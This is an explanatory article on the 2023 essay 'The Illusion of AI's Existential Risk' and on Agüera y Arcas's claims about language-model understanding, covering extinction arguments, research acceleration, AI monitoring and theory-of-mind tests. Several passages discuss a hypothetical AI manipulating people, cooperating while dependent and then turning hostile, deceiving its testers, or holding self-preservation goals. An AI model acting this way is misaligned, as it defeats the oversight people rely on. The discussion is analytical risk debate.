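# "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" and Blaise Agüera y Arcas's changing claims about AI, 2021–2026

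## The 2023 essay's case that extinction by AI is unlikely

On 18 July 2023 the magazine Noema published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers. They argued that an artificial intelligence is very unlikely to wipe out humanity of its own accord, and that governments and scientists should not rank that danger among their highest priorities. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, had already argued that the company's chatbot understood language in a meaningful sense. Three months after the essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Many people who rate AI that highly also fear it, but Agüera y Arcas did not, at least where extinction was concerned.

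Most of the AI in question consists of large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then converse and carry out tasks. ChatGPT runs on one, as did LaMDA, Google's conversational model of 2021–2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, though people disagree about where the threshold lies. "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" uses "superintelligence" to mean an AI generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task. A rogue AI pursues its own goals against human interests, unlike an AI that people misuse. "Existential risk" here means only the extinction of humanity by a rogue superintelligence, though other writers use the term more broadly.

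### The two letters and the four authors

The essay was a reply to two public appeals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute clarified in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed the letter.

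The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May. Its single sentence reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural network research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Norvig also signed, as did James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, so Agüera y Arcas was publicly disagreeing with senior people at his own company.

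His co-authors had a similar disagreement within their own institute. Blake Richards teaches computer science and neuroscience at McGill University, while Guillaume Lajoie (mathematics and statistics) and Dhanya Sridhar (computer science) teach at the Université de Montréal. All three belong to Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal. Bengio, who founded Mila and was its scientific director at the time, had also signed the pause letter, as the institute announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

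Agüera y Arcas's main texts from these years are:

- **December 2021:** *Do large language models understand us?*, an essay on the website Medium about LaMDA. The journal *Daedalus* printed a version in spring 2022, in which Agüera y Arcas (2022) held that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense".
- **June 2022:** *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness*, in *The Economist*, again with LaMDA transcripts.
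- **March 2023:** *What Language Models Mean*, a talk on the claim that language models "do understand concepts".
- **July 2023:** *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The four authors also published a shorter version in *The Economist*.
- **October 2023:** *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, with Norvig, in Noema.
- **June 2024:** *Computational Life*, with several colleagues, on computer experiments in which self-copying programs arose from random code.
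- **September 2025:** the book *What Is Intelligence?*
- **March 2026:** *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, with James Evans and Benjamin Bratton, in *Science*.

### Intelligence and extinction in nature

"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. It grants for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, though it doubts that anyone can define it well, and it calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility". The essay also accepts that AI could be implicated in the deaths of many people, perhaps millions, for example if an autonomous nuclear strike system behaved in a way its builders did not foresee. It considers a flawed and rather stupid AI more likely to cause such a disaster than a brilliant one. But it denies that rogue superintelligence is probable enough to rank with pandemics and nuclear war.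 The essay calls it "extremely unlikely" without giving a probability, which makes the claim hard to evaluate.

Richards and colleagues first dispute the argument that more intelligent species eliminate less intelligent ones, so a superintelligence would eliminate us. Their counterexample is the Late Devonian, some 370 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues add that species form a web of mutual dependence rather than a hierarchy, and that natural selection very often produces mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides.

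The plants do show that a species can cause extinctions without being clever, but they don't show that cleverness is safe. People who worry about superintelligence need only claim that a very large lead in intelligence can be enough to doom everyone else, and humans are the obvious evidence for that. "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" concedes that humans are the usual example and says that no other is known. But humans are the only species that has ever been so far ahead of the rest in planning and toolmaking, and they have exterminated a great many others, most of them without malice. Californians, for example, killed off their grizzly bears because the bears were in the way.

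One case is weak evidence for a law of nature, so "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" is right that extinction does not follow "naturally" or inevitably. But its own example of the Devonian plants gives reason for concern. The plants killed other creatures through the side effects of their spread, not through conflict, which is close to what many people fear from an AI with large projects and no particular interest in humans.

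Evolution may also tell us little about AI. Mutualism between species emerges over many generations, as partners that cooperate leave more offspring, whereas companies build AI systems deliberately, over months, and select them for other things. I think the biological argument therefore mainly rebuts one bad reason for expecting extinction, without giving a strong reason to expect harmony.

### Three routes to extinction

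"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" describes three ways one species drives another to extinction: competing with it for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or altering the climate or its habitat until it cannot survive there. According to the essay, none of these applies to AI "as it stands".

The list omits disease. A chytrid fungus that people spread around the world has driven dozens of amphibian species extinct, and it does not fit easily under any of the three headings. The omission matters because an engineered pathogen is among the most common scenarios in the literature on AI catastrophe.

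"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" argues that AI cannot hunt humans because it has no body. A superintelligence could kill on a vast scale if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such systems and hand them over. If governments are doing that, by the essay's account, everyone should be "ringing alarm bells", whether or not the AI is intelligent. In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This concern is about misuse, so it technically leaves the case against rogue AI intact. But it does mean that expert knowledge, one of the barriers on this route, is no longer held only by people.

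"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" treats environmental harm as a question of carbon emissions. It argues that AI's emissions in 2023 were tiny beside those of construction and transport, that its efficiency was improving, and that developers need to pre-train a large general model (the long first stage of its training) only once before adapting it to many uses. The last point has held up poorly, because developers keep pre-training new models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of improvement in pre-training across its models, and OpenAI had published its own record a month earlier. A larger omission is the scenario that worries people more than carbon from today's data centres, in which an AI runs industry for its own purposes and competes with people for the land, energy and minerals they depend on.

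### How long AI will need people

For that scenario, "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" argues from AI's dependence on people, which is the strongest part of its case. People supply AI with electricity, raw materials, chips and networks, and they repair whatever breaks. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and want to preserve humanity, because people are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". The essay therefore concludes that mutualism is far more likely than conflict.

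"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" also says its argument would no longer hold if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centre construction and cable-laying were all fully automated, including logistics, because an AI might then decide that humans were superfluous. According to the essay, that will probably take a long time because robotics advances much more slowly than software. Unlike robot arms, programs benefit from growing computing power and can copy themselves almost instantly.

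"For now, AI depends on us" is true, but the argument is about timing, because the claim would stop being true once automation was complete. Companies and governments have a strong incentive to keep pursuing full automation, whether it takes fifteen years or a hundred and fifty, since whoever automates first gets cheaper goods or a stronger army. A system with hostile aims that understood its situation would also have a reason to cooperate for as long as it needed people, so its cooperation would be poor evidence of what it would do afterwards.

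An AI that needed people could still treat them badly. Humans depend on chickens and have made them one of the most numerous birds on Earth, but the arrangement is not good for the chickens. An AI that needed a workforce would not need all eight billion people, and it would not need the workers to be free.

The premise has held up as a description of the physical world. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build, and both firms rely on thousands of engineers and technicians. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, roughly as many as the year before. Sales are a crude measure of what robots can do, but a supply chain that ran without people from the mine to the data centre would need many more robots. The assumption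 that software and robotics will keep advancing at different speeds is weaker. If AI takes over more engineering research, some of that research will be on robots, though how much this would narrow the gap is still a guess.

### Getting people to do the work

"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" considers one objection, that a superintelligence unable to act physically could manipulate people into building its power plants or deploying weapons for it. The essay responds by recommending work on the manipulation that already exists. Societies teach people to spot phishing emails and build software to catch them, and could do the same against AI-written deception. Guessing at the tactics of a superintelligent manipulator may be interesting, according to the essay, but yields no concrete safeguards or regulatory steps.

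That is reasonable advice on what to do this year, but it does not adequately answer the objection, which is about how likely extinction is rather than where to spend effort. Teaching people to spot phishing helps against swindlers of ordinary human ability. But "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" grants, for the sake of argument, an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task, and persuasion is one such task.

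An AI that wanted more computing power may not even need to deceive anyone. "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" says "Data centers do not build themselves" and counts any growth in AI's infrastructure as a point at which humans can intervene. But so far people have built data centres willingly, because it is profitable. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

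### Checkpoints and what happened at them

"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" uses "checkpoint" to mean a visible step on the way to extinction at which people could notice and intervene. It argues that checkpoints make extinction less likely and also make it safe to wait, since humanity "will know in advance" when the danger is becoming credible. Its other arguments, that public attention is finite and that fear of extinction resembles Pascal's wager, also depend on this advance warning.

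Others shared the intuition, including some who had signed the extinction statement. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023), a security expert who had signed the statement and partly regretted it, wrote that he expected to see new security risks coming well ahead of time. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicted that annoying machines would appear long before truly belligerent ones.

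A checkpoint protects people only if someone recognises it and then stops. Physical checkpoints are easy to recognise, since nobody could hide a mining industry that operates without human miners. Checks on what an AI is trying to do are much easier to defeat, because a deceptive system that knows people are testing it can give the answers they hope for.

By late 2026 the fastest movement had come in AI research, where the essay had set no checkpoint. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September, reported that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" meant that the model did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. The ratings need some caution because Claude made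 them. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude evaluator assign the level of automation.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, reached a similar conclusion after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed some 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

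The public could see this coming only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. The unreleased models show that the pace changed by more than one jump, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue otherwise. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who believes that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If she is right, Anthropic passed a checkpoint it had set in advance, and most outsiders learned about it afterward.

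AI capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. At Anthropic, most monitoring of agents' work is automated. The monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers see about 50 of those.

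Nobody has come near a fully automated supply chain, another of the essay's checkpoints. Companies reach the infrastructure checkpoint every time they approve a new data centre, and they have chosen to build faster. On weapons, developers have added safeguards against misuse, the sort of response to a red flag that the authors had in mind.

In response to the acceleration in research, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt "common limits" and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but warned that the proposed measure, how well a model predicts text after pre-training, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a company could make a model considerably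 more capable without changing the result.

Stopping is the harder part. The Decoder reported in June that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The company expects it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, but the systems for checking that do not yet exist.

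## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms? The essay, Mila and Bengio

Readers who doubt that the checkpoints would work might still accept the other argument against making extinction a global priority. Richards and colleagues observe that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose among them. If extinction by AI becomes one of the world's highest priorities, they argue, it will draw attention and money away from harms that AI causes now or will cause soon, such as mass surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and manipulation. Work on climate change, pandemics and nuclear war could suffer as well.

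They add that people take cues from each other about where to direct their attention, so a whole field can end up focused on one subject, and human extinction is hard to ignore. They also describe cases where the two aims conflict directly. A government afraid of an uncontrollable AI might restrict the open release of models and training data, which could make AI systems harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few large firms keep their hold on the market. These cases support their argument better than the general point about scarcity does, because no amount of extra staff or money would resolve such a conflict.

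The authors also claim that putting existential risk first may weaken work on known harms, but that "The converse is not true". Yet a regulator's time is limited, so an afternoon spent on mortgage algorithms can't be spent on loss of control. The asymmetry would hold if work on present harms also protected people against later ones, as the authors think it does. Software that catches an AI-written scam today, for example, might help against a cleverer manipulator later. But work on existential risk can also help with present problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots like ChatGPT usable, came partly from researchers who were worried about controlling far more capable systems. The authors also expect some research on existential risk to be useful immediately, for example in detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended.

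### Pascal's wager

People who worry about extinction can answer that something so bad deserves attention even if it is improbable. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation. In a utilitarian calculation, the importance of an outcome is its harm multiplied by its probability. If the harm is infinite, so is the product at any probability above zero, and the catastrophe outranks every ordinary problem, however thin the evidence for it.

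The comparison works against anyone who really does assign an infinite cost, but people can worry about extinction without doing so. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at 1% over the next fifty years and counts only the 8.2 billion people now alive. The expected loss is:

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million lives

Over fifty years that comes to about 1.6 million a year, somewhat more than the roughly 1.2 million people who die annually on the world's roads. If the chance is one in a million instead, the expected loss is 8,200 lives, or about 160 a year, and extinction by AI falls far down the list. Both calculations use the same method, and neither involves an infinite quantity. The two people disagree about the probability, and the comparison with Pascal can't settle which of them is right.

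Many researchers' estimates are nearer the first figure than the second. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. The charge of Pascalian reasoning is fairer against arguments that multiply a tiny probability by trillions of people who might live in the future. Some philosophers argue this way, but the extinction statement doesn't depend on such arguments.

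In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, Bengio came closer to the wager when he asked whether the high stakes called for a "plan B" even if the probability of catastrophe was low. But people buy fire insurance on much the same reasoning, which doesn't depend on the possible loss being infinite.

Richards and colleagues also argue that most AI researchers don't believe in the danger, because if they did, they would want to stop all AI research, outlaw the chips or bomb the data centres. A few people did want something like this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about the dangers of superintelligence, argued in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Most researchers recoil from this, but we can't infer much from that about how likely they think extinction is, because bombing would itself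 do terrible harm and might not even work. Similarly, many people think a nuclear war is more than 1% likely this century, but hardly any of them want to bomb missile factories.

Their comparison with asteroids has a similar weakness. They point out that humanity spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is improbable. But astronomers know this because they have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none of those is on course to hit us in the next century. Nobody has a comparable catalogue of the ways an AI might go wrong.

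The authors could have made a better argument, which is that money should go where it reduces harm the most. A 1% risk that nobody knows how to reduce may then deserve less money than a smaller harm with a known remedy. One of the authors made roughly this argument two months later.

### What the Mila authors were objecting to

In interviews in September 2023, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar supported research on extinction by AI, a milder position than the title of their essay suggests. Richards was happy for conferences and even funding bodies to devote themselves to it. He objected to the words "global priority", which he took to mean a status like that of global warming, where every government contributes huge sums and every researcher has to think about the problem. He would have supported a statement that extinction from AI "is something that researchers need to consider".

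Richards thought that politicians remember only a few points from a briefing, so if they hear that humanity might go extinct, they will certainly remember that instead of a duller warning, such as that current models are biased and shouldn't decide who gets a mortgage. The three also feared that vivid talk about future models makes present ones look more capable than they are and leads companies to trust them with work they can't do.

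Sridhar's argument was about remedies. She said experts disagree about whether pausing or restricting the most advanced models would make anyone safer, but they understand the dangers of lethal autonomous weapons much better and know what to do about them. This objection holds even if the probability of extinction is fairly high. But it is a weaker argument against research, because not knowing the remedy is usually a reason to look for one.

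Richards was asked how their position differed from telling people to ignore long-term climate change. He said that AI was where climate science had been in the 1970s, before the data were clear, and that he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble the climate evidence of 2000. He accepted that earlier limits on emissions would have made today's transition easier, but thought that limiting industry too early would have deprived the world of many of industry's benefits.

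The history of climate science complicates this comparison. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Later research narrowed that range without overturning it. The data of the 1970s were uncertain but already good enough to justify preparing. The evidence on AI in 2023 may not have been that good, and Richards could reasonably say that nobody had produced a comparable estimate for rogue AI.

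He was also suspicious of numerical estimates. He said a palaeontologist who doesn't know the colour of a dinosaur gains nothing by polling her colleagues for probabilities, since none of them knows either. That is a fair warning about surveys like the one with the 5% median. But it applies equally to the essay, where he and his co-authors called extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely", because that judgement also requires knowledge that, by his argument, nobody has.

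Richards again expected slow progress in robotics. He also expected many specialised AI services to come before AI agents that pursue goals over long periods. The second prediction has held up badly, as general models now carry out tasks that last many hours.

The three proposed that both camps lobby together for AI audits, systems whose workings people can interpret, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Someone worried about extinction would want all of these too, so the two camps hardly compete for attention on much of the agenda.

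### Bengio and his institute

In the essay, three Mila researchers argue against two statements that Bengio had signed. Richards and colleagues never name Bengio or claim to speak for Mila, so reading the essay as a revolt at his institute is an inference from their affiliations. They say that most of those raising the alarm are probably sincere and "simply have not considered the unintended consequences of their public declarations".

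In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* interview *‘AI Godfather’ Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio said that the most common reaction at Mila came from people who were mostly worried about current harms, including discrimination and the concentration of power. They feared that talk of risks that sounded like science fiction would detract from the discussion of injustices already under way. So the essay's worry was common at the institute, though his account doesn't show how many people there shared its view of how likely extinction is.

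The worry extended beyond Mila. Snyder (2023) reported in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* that several heads of Canadian AI companies shared it. Aidan Gomez, head of the language model company Cohere, had said in April that he was nervous that real concerns would "get washed out by concerns informed by science fiction". In June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research". The essay made a similar comparison, with Pascal, a few weeks later.

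Bengio had held something close to the essay's position until a few months earlier. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he recalled that he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI and understood the argument, but still thought existential concerns would matter only in a distant future. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed his mind, and he now estimated with 90% confidence that it was 5 to 20 years away. He had also worked on present harms for years. The Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, which the essay presents as the right sort of response to them, grew out of discussions he had started with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities.

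Bengio's post addresses how to act when experts disagree, though it doesn't mention the essay. He cites the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who discussed in 1939 whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argues that both attitudes have their place, because a scientist shouldn't claim more than the evidence supports, but someone deciding what to do can't always wait for the evidence. Richards's dinosaur is an example of the scientist's caution. Leaving a dinosaur's colour blank does no harm, but leaving the answer blank with AI also means carrying on as before.

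Bengio asked people in both camps, himself included, to watch for self-serving biases. He thought it was closed-minded to be certain of doom or to dismiss other people's fears as science fiction. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

Bengio is evidently unconvinced. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported his warning that companies racing for dominance could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own, possibly within ten years. In June 2025 he started LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding. According to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, LawZero is building "non-agentic" AI, meaning systems that don't act on goals of their own. Mila's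 new scientific director, Hugo Larochelle, opened its first conference on AI policy in January 2026, according to Mila.

Bengio, who is not a neutral observer, believes that opinion has moved towards him. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, he described a "radical shift" since 2023 among the public, decision-makers and even researchers, many of whom, he said, had been worried all along but feared being judged.

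Agüera y Arcas has instead moved towards a general theory of cooperation. Rebecca Lendl of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, introduced his talk *What is Intelligence?* (2025) as a way to move beyond the usual camps in AI. Her introduction relied on biological grounds similar to those in the 2023 essay.

### Looking for the distraction

Whether talk of extinction takes attention from other concerns is an empirical question, and "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" offers no data on it. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out two possibilities. If the supply of attention for AI's effects on society is fixed, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But alarm about extinction might make people take the whole subject more seriously and so increase the total. AI ethics would then lose attention only if the total grew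 by less than AI safety gained. The essay partly concedes the second possibility when it says that discussing rogue superintelligence could at least draw policymakers' attention to AI safety.

Häggström, a mathematician who says his sympathies are mostly with the safety side, had expected each camp to accuse the other of taking attention away from it. He found that the calls to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The side losing attention would be the one to complain, so this isn't evidence that the complaint is wrong.

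The best evidence about the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

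Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This was the closest result to a distraction effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, the estimate was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero.

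This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or misinformation. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, treating the study as having shown that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But people can rate themselves very worried about everything at once, while a legislature has limited time and must choose what to work on. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, whereas Richards and colleagues were worried about years of collective focus. Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the result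 leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The evidence about institutions is thinner. Häggström describes a study by Grunewald which found that various measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023, after that spring's open letters. The letters may have caused little of the rise, since ChatGPT had made every AI topic more prominent in the same months, but the rise is hard to reconcile with a fixed supply of attention and resources. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also covers both concerns. It bans social scoring and regulates AI in hiring and credit decisions, and it places separate duties on the makers of the most powerful general models.

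Funding may be different. Brown University's Data Science Institute (2025) published a complaint that work on existential risk has ample political and financial support, while the US administration's funding cuts fall hardest on the universities and civil society groups that study AI's effects on society. The imbalance is real, but it doesn't show that support for existential-risk work caused the cuts. The government made them, and nothing suggests that it did so to free up money for work on extinction.

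Extinction may not be the most effective message for getting people to care about AI, though one would expect it to be if it monopolised public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that concern rose when the messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that campaigns built on existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long.

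People were still having this argument in 2026. In mid-September, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR on a surge in fears of extinction. At about the same time, two left-leaning American magazines took opposite sides on the same day. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, wanted readers to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively.

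The list of neglected subjects has changed, however. In 2023, "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" included AI's effect on jobs among the subjects that talk of extinction would push aside. According to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has since told an audience of AI researchers that she saw hardly any discussion of immediate problems such as chatbot addiction, because people kept discussing "mass unemployment versus human extinction". She was complaining that jobs, along with extinction, now crowd out other subjects.

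## Conversations and tests offered as evidence of understanding and general intelligence

The July 2023 essay treated superintelligence as hypothetical, so its reassurance depends partly on how capable existing models already were. Agüera y Arcas had been writing about their capabilities since December 2021 and rated them more highly than most researchers did. His first evidence was his own typed conversations with LaMDA.

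### How LaMDA came to have a favourite island

After LaMDA had learned to predict text from the web, Google tuned it for conversation using a few thousand sample turns of dialogue that human raters had scored for qualities such as being "sensible" and "specific". In the *Daedalus* essay, Agüera y Arcas illustrates this with the question "What is your favorite island in the world?" An answer naming Hawaii gets positive feedback, while "I don't know" gets negative feedback because it is sensible but not specific. Google had added the specificity requirement so that the model could not score well by giving vague answers.

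LaMDA told Agüera y Arcas that it liked Crete. It had never been to an island, so it had to make up any specific answer. He called this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. When he offered "Lambda Island" instead, LaMDA stuck with Crete and mentioned the palace of Knossos. He thought this consistency mattered because people also build trust by sticking to their stated preferences and promises.

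Agüera y Arcas opened one of his first conversations with LaMDA by asking whether it was a philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner life. LaMDA replied that it had consciousness and feelings. But Google had trained it to favor specific answers over admissions of ignorance, so it would probably have said something similar whether or not it was true. He agreed that the exchange proved nothing.

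### Alice's hidden glasses

Another conversation is a better test because its question has a right answer. Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA to imagine that Alice puts her glasses in a coffee table's drawer and forgets them when she leaves the room. Without her knowledge, Bob moves the glasses under a sofa cushion. Alice comes back, flustered, and Bob says nothing. Agüera y Arcas asked where she would look first. LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer, but that Bob had hidden the glasses under a cushion.

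This is a version of the false-belief task, which psychologists have used since 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can hold false beliefs. It tests "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others think and feel. To pass, you have to remember both where the glasses are and where Alice thinks they are. Young children often say she will look under the cushion, because that's where the glasses are. LaMDA correctly named both places.

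A model could also get this right without tracking anyone's beliefs. The web contains many retellings of the task with different names and objects, and in nearly all of them the person looks in the original place. A simple control would be to let Alice watch Bob through a glass door. The correct answer would then be the cushion, but a model repeating the usual pattern would still say the drawer. Agüera y Arcas didn't report trying this kind of control.

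The psychologist Tomer Ullman did so with a later model. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he altered some standard stories so that nobody in them was mistaken. In the original version of one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who hasn't looked inside believes the label. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered as if she couldn't see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a partial defence by Pi and colleagues, who found that many such errors disappeared once the story stated that the contents of a transparent bag are visible. Some of the failures therefore came from missing this fact rather than from misunderstanding beliefs, though most people would not need to be told it.

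### A larger test, with LaMDA in it

The more ambitious dialogue in *The Economist* concerned three children. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion, he crushes it, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. LaMDA suggested that Ramesh might be pleased Lucy was learning that Mateo wasn't always a good playmate. Agüera y Arcas called this "high order social modelling", since it concerns what one child feels about what another has learned about a third. In a talk that September, he said his team was testing the ability with Robin Dunbar, the anthropologist behind the theory that human intelligence grew out of social life. LaMDA's answers seemed to get worse at higher orders, much as people's do.

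The published results look worse for LaMDA. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024), which Agüera y Arcas and Dunbar co-authored, tested five models with true-or-false statements about seven short stories, newly written so that no model could have seen them in training. The statements ranged from second-order to sixth-order ("I think that you believe that she knows" is third-order). LaMDA answered "true" to every statement and so scored 50%.

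That result doesn't quite refute the essays, because Street and colleagues tested a 35-billion-parameter LaMDA with no fine-tuning, while the conversations in *The Economist* came from a 137-billion-parameter version that Google had tuned for dialogue. An untuned model may just be bad at answering true-or-false questions. Still, this was the systematic test of the ability that the conversations were supposed to show, and LaMDA scored no better than chance.

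GPT-4 did far better, and its overall score did not differ significantly from that of adults. On sixth-order statements it scored 92.9% against 82.1% for humans, but this difference was not significant either. The comparison was fairly demanding because Street and colleagues collected more than 29,000 human responses and scored the majority's answer to each statement, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's.

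Tests of larger samples of models also suggest a real but uneven ability to reason about beliefs. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott and colleagues tested 41 models with public weights and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character could know. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) that models trained to reason before answering do better when the test stories are altered. They attribute this to a more reliable search for the right answer, and doubt that the models think about minds in a new way. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), performance remains brittle, and a model that correctly predicts what someone believes doesn't always act on the prediction.

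### Understanding "in any falsifiable sense"

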